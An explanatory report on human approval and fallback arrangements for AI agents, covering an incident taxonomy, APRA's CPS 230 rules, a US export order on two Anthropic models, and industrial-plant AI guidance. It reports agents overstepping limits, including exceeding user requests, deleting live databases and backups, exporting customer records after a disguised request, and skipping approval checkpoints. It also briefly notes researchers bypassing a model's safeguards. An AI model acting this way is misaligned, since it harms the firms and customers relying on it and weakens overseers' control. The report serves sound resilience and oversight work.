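The insurer can measure how often reviewers catch wrong proposals by adding deliberately wrong ones to the queue, with payment switched off for those claims. If it adds 50 over a month and reviewers reject 35, the estimated catch rate is 70%, and the true rate probably lies between 56% and 81%. The approval rate is less informative because a reviewer who approves 99% of claims may be careless, or the agent may be good.

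A second reviewer can help less if they know the first one's verdict. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, only 9% get past both, but 30% get through if the second sees the first one's approval and simply agrees. An organisation that requires two reviews should therefore hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided.

### Twelve ways that people and agents fail together

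Wang and colleagues provide a wider view of what approval can miss. They searched 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents by product name, by tag and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 against news reports. They kept 695, excluding cases that involved no real agent, caused no actual harm, or did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

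Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of these incidents and grouped similar descriptions into 12 failure modes, revising the groups more than sixteen times. They then classified 139 incidents separately to check their agreement. They mostly agreed, and they divided up the rest of the incidents. One incident can belong to several modes, so the counts below add up to more than 695. The right-hand column is an inference from the definitions, not a finding of the study.

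| Failure mode | Incidents | Could an approval point prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 261 | Yes, if that action has to wait |
| Users can't tell where information came from | 224 | Only if the approver checks the sources |
| Nobody notices an error before it does harm | 152 | Only if the approver spots it |
| Users don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | Only if someone reviews its messages |
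| Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | Yes, for actions that have to wait |
| People see the failure but have no time to stop it | 60 | Yes, by creating a pause |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over time | 56 | Rarely, as each step may look acceptable |
| People come to depend on the agent | 54 | No; the approver may be one of them |
| The agent's authority spreads beyond its purpose | 44 | Not if it can bypass approval |
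| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over fails | 42 | Only for actions not yet taken |
| Nobody can repair the harm | 42 | Only by preventing the action |
| Users can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | Partly; it shows the actions that wait |

The counts come from publicly reported incidents, so they don't show how common each failure is. The researchers also sampled 280 of the records they had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed about 230 incidents in all. All 23 fit an existing failure mode, so the list of modes seems more reliable than the counts.

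Requiring approval helps most when an agent acts too fast for anyone to step in. At PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. An approval step would have given a person the chance to refuse either action.

But an approval pause helps only if someone puts it before the right operation. The PocketOS agent deleted live data with an access key that the company had obtained for managing web addresses. The company had not realised that the key also allowed deletion, so an approval rule based on the key's intended use would not have covered it. Wang and colleagues list the lack of a checkpoint before a critical operation among the ways checkpoints fail. An agent may also skip the checkpoint or, like Kiro, inherit a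 person's access, and reviewers may approve without looking.

Even an attentive approver can miss other failures. An agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The code looked normal, and a reviewer who didn't run it could easily have missed the mistake. Gradual drift is even harder for an approver to catch. Over three weeks, customers talked a Claude agent that ran an office vending business into discounts and free goods until the business went broke. An approver might reasonably have allowed any one of the early discounts, so the owner would also have needed a limit on total losses.

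Reducing an agent's independence doesn't remove these problems, because all 12 failure modes occurred both when a person took part at every stage and when the agent mostly worked alone. The taxonomy leaves out the simplest failure, which is the agent being down.

### What remains after a rejection

If a second engineer had refused to let Kiro delete the environment, Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up, but an engineer would still have had to find another way to fix the bug that Kiro was working on. Likewise, when a payment is rejected at the insurer, somebody still has to assess the claim.

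Rejected claims therefore go to the fallback, and their number can rise suddenly. If the handler normally rejects two of the 40 large claims each day, reassessing them takes less than 40 minutes. If the agent gets worse and the handler rejects 20, it takes most of another handler's day. A sharp rise in rejections would be a good trigger for switching all large claims to manual assessment, but only while the approver is still reading what they approve. It could catch faults that a counter of failed requests would miss.

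Approval can't reverse a mistake that has already gone through. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who let Claude Code update his website without approving each step, lost a live database holding years of course data. He recovered it with help from AWS support, Nolan reports. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire section of a user's disk while clearing one project's temporary files. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Recovery depends on what the agent's action leaves intact, so before an approver makes a mistake, an organisation needs backups that the agent has no permission to delete.

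## What Australia's bank regulator expects when AI supports critical operations

Australian banks, insurers and pension funds have a legal duty to keep their critical operations running through a severe disruption. In April 2026, their regulator told all of them to have fallbacks where those operations use AI. By contrast, Amazon sets its own rule for how many people must review a change, and AWS's advice and the NIST framework are voluntary.

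Australia's bank regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), supervises institutions that hold about A$9.8 trillion for depositors, insurance customers and members of superannuation (workplace pension) funds.

### What APRA found

In late 2025, APRA looked at how 11 banks, insurers and superannuation trustees were using AI. It published its findings on 30 April 2026 in a letter to the whole industry. APRA (2026) reported that many institutions were trying out or introducing AI to write software, sort insurance claims, process loan applications, detect fraud and deal with customers.

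The institutions were poorly prepared to lose access to AI. Some relied heavily on one supplier for several uses of AI. Few could show robust contingency plans or a tested way to leave or replace a critical AI supplier. Boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and did not examine closely enough how an unpredictable model could affect critical operations. Access controls had not yet been adapted to AI agents, a weakness that accounts of Amazon's Kiro incident also describe.

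APRA also criticised institutions for checking their models through occasional samples, which work poorly for a model whose performance drifts. The travel insurer's blind reassessments would suit such a model better than an annual audit because they happen every day.

The regulator's letter has one sentence on fallbacks: "Where AI supports critical operations, credible fallback processes are required." The sentence is in a list of expectations about information security, which doesn't specify how large a fallback should be or who should provide it. Elsewhere in the letter, the regulator asks institutions to consider whether they could realistically replace a critical AI supplier, including in a failure that affects many firms at once.

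The letter does not name any institution or give counts, so "few" could mean none of the 11 or three of them. The 11 institutions were among the largest in the country, and smaller firms may depend less on AI or may have prepared even less.

### Which parts are law

APRA's letter did not propose new requirements at this stage, according to RegTech Analyst's *APRA calls for better AI risk management in finance*. The binding requirements are in APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), which applies whatever technology a firm uses. A companion guide, APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), describes sound practice but is not enforceable.

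CPS 230 took effect on 1 July 2025, and smaller institutions had an extra year to meet some of its requirements, according to APRA's *Response to submissions*. The table explains the main terms of CPS 230, assuming that the travel insurer operates in Australia.

| Term | Meaning in CPS 230 | At the travel insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Critical operation | A process that would materially harm customers, or the firm's role in the financial system, if disrupted beyond tolerance | Claims processing |
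| Tolerance levels | The longest disruption, the greatest loss of data and the lowest level of service that the firm will accept | An hour for hospital cases and a week for lost bags; at most an hour's decisions lost; 100 claims a day by hand |
| Material service provider | A provider the firm relies on for a critical operation, or one that exposes it to material operational risk | The company that supplies the agent's model |
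| Business continuity plan | How the firm would stay within tolerance during a disruption, including the triggers for acting | The ten-minute trigger and the four handlers |
| Continuity testing | A programme covering every critical operation, with an exercise each year and a range of "severe but plausible" scenarios | A day of claims without the agent |

An insurer must treat claims processing as critical unless it can justify doing otherwise, and the same applies to payments at a bank and fund administration at a superannuation trustee. Every firm must also treat customer enquiries as critical. If a firm decides that one of these processes isn't critical, APRA expects a legally accountable senior executive to approve the written reasons and the firm to review them every year.

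The first of the three tolerance levels is tolerable downtime. Under CPS 230, the board must approve this limit, and a firm that exceeds it must notify APRA within 24 hours. Because the firm proposes its own limit, it could in principle choose one generous enough to pass every test, but APRA can order a change or set the limit itself.

A single limit can also hide urgent cases. If the insurer set a two-day limit for all claims processing, it could meet that limit while a patient waited two days for an operation. The guide tells firms to consider the effect on customers when they set a limit. That should lead the insurer to separate hospital cases from lost bags, but it has to make that split itself.

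None of the three levels directly measures whether the work is correct. An agent that gives prompt but wrong answers causes no delay and loses no data. The insurer would still have to report the errors within 72 hours if it judged them likely to have a material financial impact, but it could do so only after someone found them. It would be sensible to include a maximum error rate in the minimum level of service.

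If the insurer buys claims software that contains another company's model, CPS 230 calls the model's maker a fourth party. APRA expects a prudent firm to take reasonable steps to list the fourth parties involved in a critical operation. An insurer that hasn't done this might not learn which model its claims software uses until the software stops working.

A firm must hold a testing exercise every year, but the guide allows it to cover all its critical operations over a cycle of, for example, three years. Claims handlers could therefore go almost three years between tests, whereas AWS recommends a full drill twice a year.

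### How a missing fallback becomes a finding

A company that runs its own gap check, like the home insurer with six adjusters, can decide to accept the gaps it finds, but a regulated firm must also satisfy a supervisor. The letter, standard and guide together suggest a sequence a supervisor would follow to investigate a missing fallback, though the letter doesn't describe one.

In its letter, APRA expects every firm to keep an inventory of its AI tools and uses, and a supervisor at the travel insurer could start there. The inventory lists a claims agent, so the supervisor asks which critical operation the agent supports. APRA requires firms to document the people, technology and service providers behind each critical operation, so the agent and its supplier should appear under claims processing. If they are missing, the supervisor has a finding, because the insurer doesn't know what its critical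 operation depends on.

The supervisor would next look at the tolerance levels and the latest test. Suppose the insurer has tested its plan every year by shutting down a data centre and moving its software to another one. The insurer passed, but the agent kept working throughout because its model runs on the supplier's computers, so nobody assessed a claim by hand. CPS 230 requires test scenarios to include disruption at material service providers, so the supervisor could find the testing inadequate without showing that the four handlers would fail.

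Suppose instead that the insurer did switch off the agent, and that the four handlers managed 100 claims a day when the board had promised at least 150. The insurer would then know that it was 50 claims a day short. According to the guide, the test report should state whether the firm met its tolerance levels, the root cause of any problem, the deadline for fixing it and who is accountable for doing so.

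The last step is to find the person responsible for the fallback. Under CPS 230, the board is ultimately accountable and must give senior managers clear roles. The guide also expects the firm to name a responsible person for each material supplier arrangement. For an AI claims agent, two people may be responsible, since the head of claims oversees the claims handlers and the chief technology officer oversees the supplier. Each may have assumed that the other had arranged the fallback.

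The firm must then keep the weakness in its record of operational risks until it is fixed. If APRA considers the weakness material, it can require an independent review or a repair programme, make the firm hold more capital, or impose conditions on its licence. Shareholders can't put that capital to other uses, so a fallback gap can cost them money. The standard also prohibits a firm from relying on a service provider unless the firm can still meet all its prudential obligations. Saving money is therefore a weak defence for an insurer that can't pay hospitals when its agent fails.

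### The US order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The April letter mentions Anthropic's Mythos only as a tool that could help cyberattackers. APRA later had another reason to worry about it. In a speech that MLex (2026) dated 25 June, APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey said that a critical process depending on one foreign frontier model could be disrupted "by a regulatory decision made overseas". She called this "sovereign access risk". She said firms should ask who controls access to a model, where it is hosted, what happens if someone withdraws it, and what their fallback is.

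She was referring to the US order of 12 June. Anthropic had earlier chosen to limit an advanced Mythos model to about 50 large US companies, then opened access to selected organisations abroad, including some in Australia. The US government intervened within days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that Friday to put both models under export controls. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US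 use of export controls for this kind of purpose.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users, not only the foreign nationals covered by the order, because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. An Australian bank would have lost access even with reliable checks.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick had confirmed the change. The government had approved Mythos 5's return to some US organisations on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for international partners. According to a one-line update on 1 July, access to both models is restored.

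No bank could have predicted the order from its own dealings with Anthropic. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Either way, a good service record and a carefully negotiated contract would not have kept the model running.

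Still, the June order was a mild test. The two models had been out for three days, so hardly any firm could have built a critical operation around them. Anthropic's older models kept working, and most firms could go back to what they had used on the Monday. An order would do far more damage if it covered a model that a firm had used to assess claims for a year, or every model from the same country.

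The model also behaved differently when it returned. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a firm that used Fable 5 to maintain payment software might have found a different model doing some of the work. The firm would have needed to test the service again before relying on it, even though the name had not changed.

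### Why a procedure for a two-hour outage is not enough

A procedure for a short outage relies on the agent coming back. During a two-hour outage at the travel insurer, 100 claims arrive and the four handlers assess about 25, taking the hospital cases first. Once the agent is back, it can clear the rest, and the handlers return to their usual jobs.

Now suppose the agent doesn't come back, the insurer has no substitute, and 400 claims keep arriving every day. The backlog grows by 300 claims a day. If the handlers take claims in order, apart from the few hospital cases, a claim that arrives *t* days after the loss has 400*t* claims ahead of it, and they clear 100 a day:

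waiting time = 400*t* ÷ 100 − *t* = 3*t* days

Claims that arrive 2⅓ days after the loss wait the full week that the limit allows, and the handlers reach them on the tenth day. From then on, the insurer is outside its tolerance. If the loss lasted 19 days, as it did for Fable 5, 5,700 claims would be waiting at the end, the oldest for two weeks. The same four people would have coped easily with the two-hour outage using the same procedure.

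The insurer therefore needs a second trigger, for the moment when it stops waiting and starts replacing the agent. On 12 June, nobody outside the US government could have known whether the order would last a weekend or for good. The latest moment to start is:

day on which the fallback exceeds its tolerance − days needed to bring in a replacement

If replacing the model takes six days, the insurer has to start by the end of the third day. It may waste some money if the original model is available again on the fifth.

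Testing the replacement could take as little as three days. By Tan's rule, a 1% error limit needs about 300 correct decisions in a row, and the handlers produce 100 decisions a day to compare with. This assumes that the new model gets every one right and that the handlers' own answers are reliable. Signing a contract, connecting the software and checking that the new supplier is allowed to see medical letters could easily take longer, but the insurer can do most of this in advance.

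| | Two-hour outage | Permanent withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Work that isn't urgent | Waits for the agent | Needs someone or something else to do it |
| Staff | Borrowed from other jobs for a few hours | Hired, trained or replaced by a new system |
| Instructions, test cases and past decisions | Can stay with the supplier | Need copies the firm can open without the supplier |
| End of the fallback | The agent passes its checks | A replacement passes them, or the firm redesigns the service |

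CPS 230 partly separates the two problems. For each material arrangement, a firm must be able to carry out its continuity plan and make an "orderly exit". APRA suggests that a firm's supplier policy should cover a provider that can't deliver for an extended period. But "orderly" suggests an exit with notice, and Anthropic's customers got no notice.

A second American supplier would have been an adequate replacement in June, when the order covered only two models, but it might not help with a wider export control. A firm that keeps a copy of a model on its own computers could probably keep using it if the licence and the law still allowed this, though it would need people who can run it. In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, treats foreign control of AI suppliers as a matter for boards, according to iTnews' *Foreign control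 of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*.

### Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Singapore's approach comes closest to a set of rules written specifically for AI. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, and it took comments until the end of January 2026. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. The authority's guidelines are not legally binding even once final, but it considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risks.

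British rules resemble CPS 230. Since 31 March 2025, banks and insurers have been required to keep each important service within an "impact tolerance", the maximum disruption it can tolerate, in severe but plausible scenarios. Firms can choose how to do this. A manual workaround is acceptable if it keeps the service within its tolerance, so one that works only for the first hour is of little use. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises these firms, also expects plans for a "stressed exit", when a supplier fails and there is no time for an orderly handover.

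The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. Under Article 28, the plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically, and firms must identify alternative solutions. Contracts for these services must also provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps working while the customer moves elsewhere. This would be useful if a supplier raised its prices or went out of business slowly, but it would not have helped on 12 June, because a supplier can't keep working when its government has ordered it to stop at once.

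### Cost, feasibility and the word "credible"

On the same day as the AI letter, APRA eased CPS 230 because firms could not always comply with its contract rules. APRA's *Final targeted amendments to CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) exempts arrangements with certain providers that don't negotiate their terms, such as central banks and clearing houses. For these arrangements, a firm doesn't have to secure the usual contract or show that it can make an orderly exit.

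A small insurer has a similar problem with a large AI company, which is unlikely to rewrite its standard terms for one customer. But Bright Law's *Operational risk management CPS 230 amendments* does not list AI suppliers among the exempt categories. Non-negotiable terms alone do not qualify a supplier for exemption, so the insurer would have to ask APRA for an individual one. APRA has good reason to be reluctant, because the insurer can choose another model or do the step without AI, while it has no alternative to the central bank.

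The objection about cost is stronger, because an insurer that kept all sixteen handlers needed to match its agent would lose much of what it gained from using one. APRA also warns that failing to adopt AI may put a business at a strategic disadvantage. But CPS 230 lets the insurer keep fewer handlers by setting a lower level of service for a disruption and securing some of the necessary capacity through an agreement with another company. Four handlers are enough for a short outage if the insurer has a realistic limit for lost-bag claims and a replacement model ready for a long outage.

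Replacing foreign suppliers with local ones would be much harder. *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reports that 80 of APRA's top 100 service providers are offshore. That figure covers service providers in general, so it doesn't show how many firms depend on a foreign AI model, but it suggests that few could completely avoid the effects of decisions made abroad. *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026) reports that APRA has promised to keep the overall regulatory burden broadly flat by cutting duplicate reporting.

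APRA uses the word "credible" in the letter, the standard and the guide but doesn't define it in any of them, which makes it harder for firms to decide how much to spend on a fallback. No other regulator seems to have defined a credible fallback for AI either. An exact definition would be difficult because a fallback that is ample for a small pension fund could be useless at a bank that makes millions of payments a day.

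CPS 230 comes closest in its requirements for internal auditors, who must assure the board that the plan is a credible account of how the firm would keep critical operations within tolerance through severe disruptions, and that the firm has tested it satisfactorily. Similarly, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), by APRA and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the markets and consumer regulator, includes "tested fallback arrangements" among its examples of evidence that a firm is prepared for a supplier's failure. The paper summarises nine meetings the two regulators held with more than 380 organisations.

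On that reading, a fallback is credible if the firm has used it in a realistic test, with the AI switched off, and stayed within limits its board had approved beforehand. The travel insurer's four handlers could meet that standard for an outage of a few hours, but not for one lasting a month, however well they followed the procedure.

Firms may soon have to show more. In November, APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said that two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had worsened (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*). Recamara reports that APRA will model disruption caused by AI for the first time in its 2027 stress test. APRA can also require firms to rehearse a scenario it chooses, and the sudden withdrawal of a foreign model would be an obvious candidate.

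## Official guidance on running industrial plants without AI

If the software controlling a chemical plant stops, liquid may keep flowing into a vessel and steam may keep heating it. Unlike insurance claims, which can wait in a queue when an insurer's agent stops, the plant needs a person or another system to take control within minutes, or it has to shut down safely. Engineers have prepared for control equipment failures for decades, and government agencies have begun to advise on how AI fits into those preparations.

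### The layers of control in a plant

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a mixture of liquids by heating it, so that the liquid with the lower boiling point evaporates first. Several layers of equipment and people keep the column's temperature, pressure and liquid level within limits.

| Layer | What it does at the column |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Adjusts the valves continuously to hold each measurement at a target, called a setpoint |
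| Alarms | Alert an operator in the control room when a measurement leaves its normal range |
| Safety shutdown | Cuts off the heat and the incoming liquid if a measurement reaches a dangerous limit |

The safety shutdown works independently of ordinary control, so a fault in one shouldn't disable the other. It responds to physical conditions such as high pressure, whatever caused them. Plants also use interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. An interlock might prevent a heater from starting while the column is empty.

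AI usually belongs in the first two layers or above them. The clearest official account is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies. Companies typically use predictive models near the machinery to spot early signs of faults or recommend settings, and language models in the business offices, on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

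Most AI near the machinery is therefore not an agent like those that assess insurance claims, but a plant that depends on it still needs a fallback. The fallback depends on how directly the AI acts. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes AI that suggests setpoints to operators, AI that enters setpoints itself, and AI that moves the valves. If AI that only suggests setpoints stops, operators can choose them without it. If AI that enters setpoints stops, the ordinary control system can keep holding the last ones, which may be good enough until conditions change. If AI that moves the valves stops, the process is left without control.

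### What stood behind the AI in the Yokogawa trial

In a test by Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR, AI operated the valves of a distillation column at a JSR plant in Japan for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The column separated two substances with similar boiling points, using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could disrupt it by suddenly changing the air temperature.

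The standard automatic method, PID control, could not handle the column. It adjusts a valve according to how far a measurement has strayed from its setpoint, and it works poorly when several disturbances occur at once. A more advanced method, which predicts how the process will respond, also failed. Operators therefore judged how far to open the valves and entered the settings by hand, around the clock.

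The AI learned by trial and error in a simulator engineers had built from the plant's design data. The companies then checked its behaviour against past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They let it control the real column only after these checks. During the 35 days, people only had to monitor it, and the products met the required standard.

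The plant kept its existing interlocks, and its control system worked alongside emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. Yokogawa also mentions planned responses to an AI malfunction but doesn't say who would have taken over or how quickly. The obvious candidates were the operators who had set the valves until the trial began. Ordinary automation had never managed this part of the column, so the realistic choices were manual control and a shutdown.

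Manual control was a strong fallback in January 2022 because the operators had been doing it every day, but it may be weaker now. Yokogawa (2023) reports that ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's synthetic rubber business, formally adopted the AI after almost a year of testing. The AI had run stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and operators no longer needed to enter anything by hand. A manager at the company described the retirement of experienced staff as a severe challenge for the industry. AI helps with that shortage, but the retiring staff are also the ones who know how to run a column without it.

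Going back to manual control would also use more energy, though the increase is tolerable for a few days. The AI cut steam use by 40%, so operators who matched their old performance would need about two-thirds more steam than the AI does.

Both accounts are company announcements, and neither includes a record of anyone practicing manual control since the AI took over. Yokogawa reports no problems during the long test, which is a good sign for the AI but means the fallback was never tried, as in Tan's wing study.

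### What the cyber agencies recommend

The nine agencies, from seven countries, published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It covers operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. The NSA (2025), a US intelligence agency that helped write it, stresses that companies should add AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

The main recommendation on fallbacks is to have mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to "traditional automation or manual" control. Many processes have both options, but the column in the Yokogawa trial had only manual control to fall back on. A company in that position needs to take more care to maintain its operators' skills.

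CISA and its partners also want plants to set thresholds for leaving the AI, such as when its output falls below an acceptable level of performance or safety. They leave the figures to each plant. For a vessel that is filling up, the calculation starts with:

time until shutdown = room left below the shutdown level ÷ (inflow − outflow)

Suppose the bottom of a column has room for another 6 cubic metres of liquid before the safety shutdown acts, and inflow exceeds outflow by 0.2 cubic metres a minute. The operators have 30 minutes before the column shuts down. If they need 20 minutes to steady it by hand, they have to take over while at least 4 cubic metres of room remains. This is slightly cautious, because they would start correcting the flow before the 20 minutes were up. If the imbalance were 0.5 cubic metres a minute, they would have only 12 minutes, and the column would probably shut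 down before they could steady it.

The agencies want plants to cover the AI's possible failures in their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. They also recommend listing the other components that rely on it. If the AI sorts alarms by importance, operators who bypass it will get an unsorted list when they are busiest.

The agencies advise plant owners to specify in the purchase contract when they can turn AI features off, and to keep control of doing so. They also suggest asking whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection, because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need one. They warn that foreign suppliers may have to follow their own governments' orders. Six months after the guidance, Anthropic followed such an order when it disabled Fable 5.

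The recommended operating procedures cover normal work, interventions and incidents, so that everyone knows their role. Training should teach staff to check the AI against alternative sensors. The agencies' examples include vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the human senses. If a level gauge sticks and misleads the AI, switching to manual control won't prevent a mistake if the operator relies on the same gauge. Checking a second gauge or walking out to look at the vessel could reveal the fault.

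The agencies share Bainbridge's worry that staff who rely on automation may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They suggest that involving staff in the AI's decisions helps keep them trained, though approving a valve setting gives less practice than choosing one.

The agencies also recommend limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before an operator notices. At ENEOS Materials, AI controls the column and people only watch. That makes the independent shutdown more important, but it doesn't make the column unsafe.

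All of this is voluntary, and the agencies don't specify how long a plant should be able to run without AI or how often staff should practise. Their worked example assesses a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It lists the people affected, the security requirements and targets such as 25% less downtime, but not what the engineers would do if the predictions stopped. They could go back to servicing the generator on a fixed schedule, though nothing in the example would prompt a company copying it to write that down.

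### Proving that a plant can run for 72 hours

A 2026 proposal focused on chemical plants would require a plant to demonstrate in practice that it can run for 72 hours without AI and stay within agreed limits on errors. A written instruction to switch to manual control would not be enough, because it doesn't show that staff can do so. The proposal also sets out three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Examples at a distillation column |
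|---|---|
| Health of the AI | A sensor that feeds the AI fails, or the valves start swinging back and forth after its changes |
| Safety | Pressure approaches the shutdown limit, or operators get a confirmed alarm for a gas leak |
| Human judgement | The AI's recommendation conflicts with what operators can see, or security staff suspect tampering |

Any one of these would be enough reason to switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice. The third is the most useful for catching errors that automatic monitoring misses, because an operator can act on a suspicion without having to prove that the AI is wrong. But limiting the AI to advice is a poor choice if someone may have tampered with it, because the operators would still see its bad advice.

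The operator at the control desk could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a specialist. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off, typically 24 to 72 hours, and whether to shut the unit down if conditions didn't improve. Security staff would contain and investigate the fault, but they couldn't veto an urgent safety decision. This division is sensible because the first person to see the problem can act on it, and the person who already answers for the unit makes the more consequential decision.

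The plant would also set a target time for reaching stable manual control, such as 30 minutes, and test it in a simulator or a controlled drill. It is better to base this target on how quickly the process can reach its limits, because no single figure suits every process. In the column with 6 cubic metres of room, operators who took exactly 30 minutes would gain stable control just as the safety shutdown acted.

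Before bringing the AI back, engineers would find the root cause, check the data and the model, and get formal approval for the change. The AI would then make recommendations while people kept control, and staff would compare its recommendations with the operators' decisions for a trial period. Managers would check whether operators could still correctly disagree with the AI. The AI would control the unit again only after this trial.

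The comparison is harder than it is for insurance claims. An insurer can recheck a claim to work out which payment was correct. At a column, if the AI recommends opening a valve to 40% and the operator chooses 55%, nobody sees what 40% would have done. Engineers could try both settings in a simulator, provided it still matches the plant.

The proposal uses a hypothetical exercise at a high-pressure column to show what might go wrong. After three years of optimising the column and sorting its alarms, the AI starts to push the column too hard. The operators switch the AI off and leave the safety shutdown active. They lose the screen that summarised the plant's limits, the alarm list becomes noisier, and newer staff aren't sure what the normal settings are. One junior operator has only seen the column run without the AI in training slides. The team expects to steady the column in 15 to 30 minutes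 but needs much longer. The exercise contains no data from a real plant, so it can't show how long real operators would take, but it is a useful list of things to check in a real drill.

The 72-hour figure is also somewhat arbitrary. It is far longer than a brief fault and far shorter than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable. Its one practical merit is that no single crew can cover it. 72 hours is six 12-hour shifts, and if only one crew has practised manual control and needs every other shift off, it can cover only three. A two-hour drill with the best crew on a weekday morning would not reveal that shortage.

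The proposal gives no estimate of the cost of such drills. At a column with the same steam savings as the one in Japan, three days of manual running would use about two extra days' worth of steam, or roughly 0.5% of a year's supply. Spoiled product or an accident during the drill could cost much more. A company might reasonably start in a simulator, then let each crew run the real column for one shift with the AI on standby.

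### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will legally require human oversight of AI that it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can spot anomalies, override the output, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

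The law is less demanding about backups. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults, but it says only that robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when something is abnormal. An AI system that stops safely could fit that description even if nobody can do its work afterwards. Neither text requires a water company to keep enough staff to run its pumps by hand.

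These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

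If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the rules start, the rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private water company that installs AI in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without complying with either article.

The infrastructure category is also narrow. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One of the Commission's examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Chemical plants aren't on the list, although the product rules could cover AI in some of their equipment. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes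 the Commission's draft guidelines as a narrow gateway because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

AI that schedules a water company's pumps to save electricity is hard to classify. According to the July amendment, a system meant only to optimise performance does not have a safety function, which suggests that the scheduler is exempt. But the new legal definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, or property. If a fault in the scheduler could leave a town without water, a regulator might argue that it meets this definition. The company should plan for that failure whether or not the scheduler is exempt.

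### Where shutting down works as a fallback

The agencies note that each sector has its own safe states. For a distillation column, the safe state is usually a shutdown. The heat goes off, the incoming liquid stops, and the column cools and loses pressure. The company loses production, but it can supply customers from stock for a while. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for this kind of process. Shutdown also protects the plant from operators who are out of practice, who then don't have to keep the column running while they work out what has gone wrong.

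A water company can stop its pumps just as easily, but its customers go on using water. If a town has 6,000 cubic metres in its tank and uses 500 an hour, the stored water lasts 12 hours. After that the taps run dry, firefighters have no supply, and dirty water can seep into pipes that have lost their pressure. A short stop could still be the right choice if, for example, the AI had been adding the wrong dose of a treatment chemical. Staff would have up to 12 hours to correct the dose before the town ran out, provided the water already in the tank was safe.

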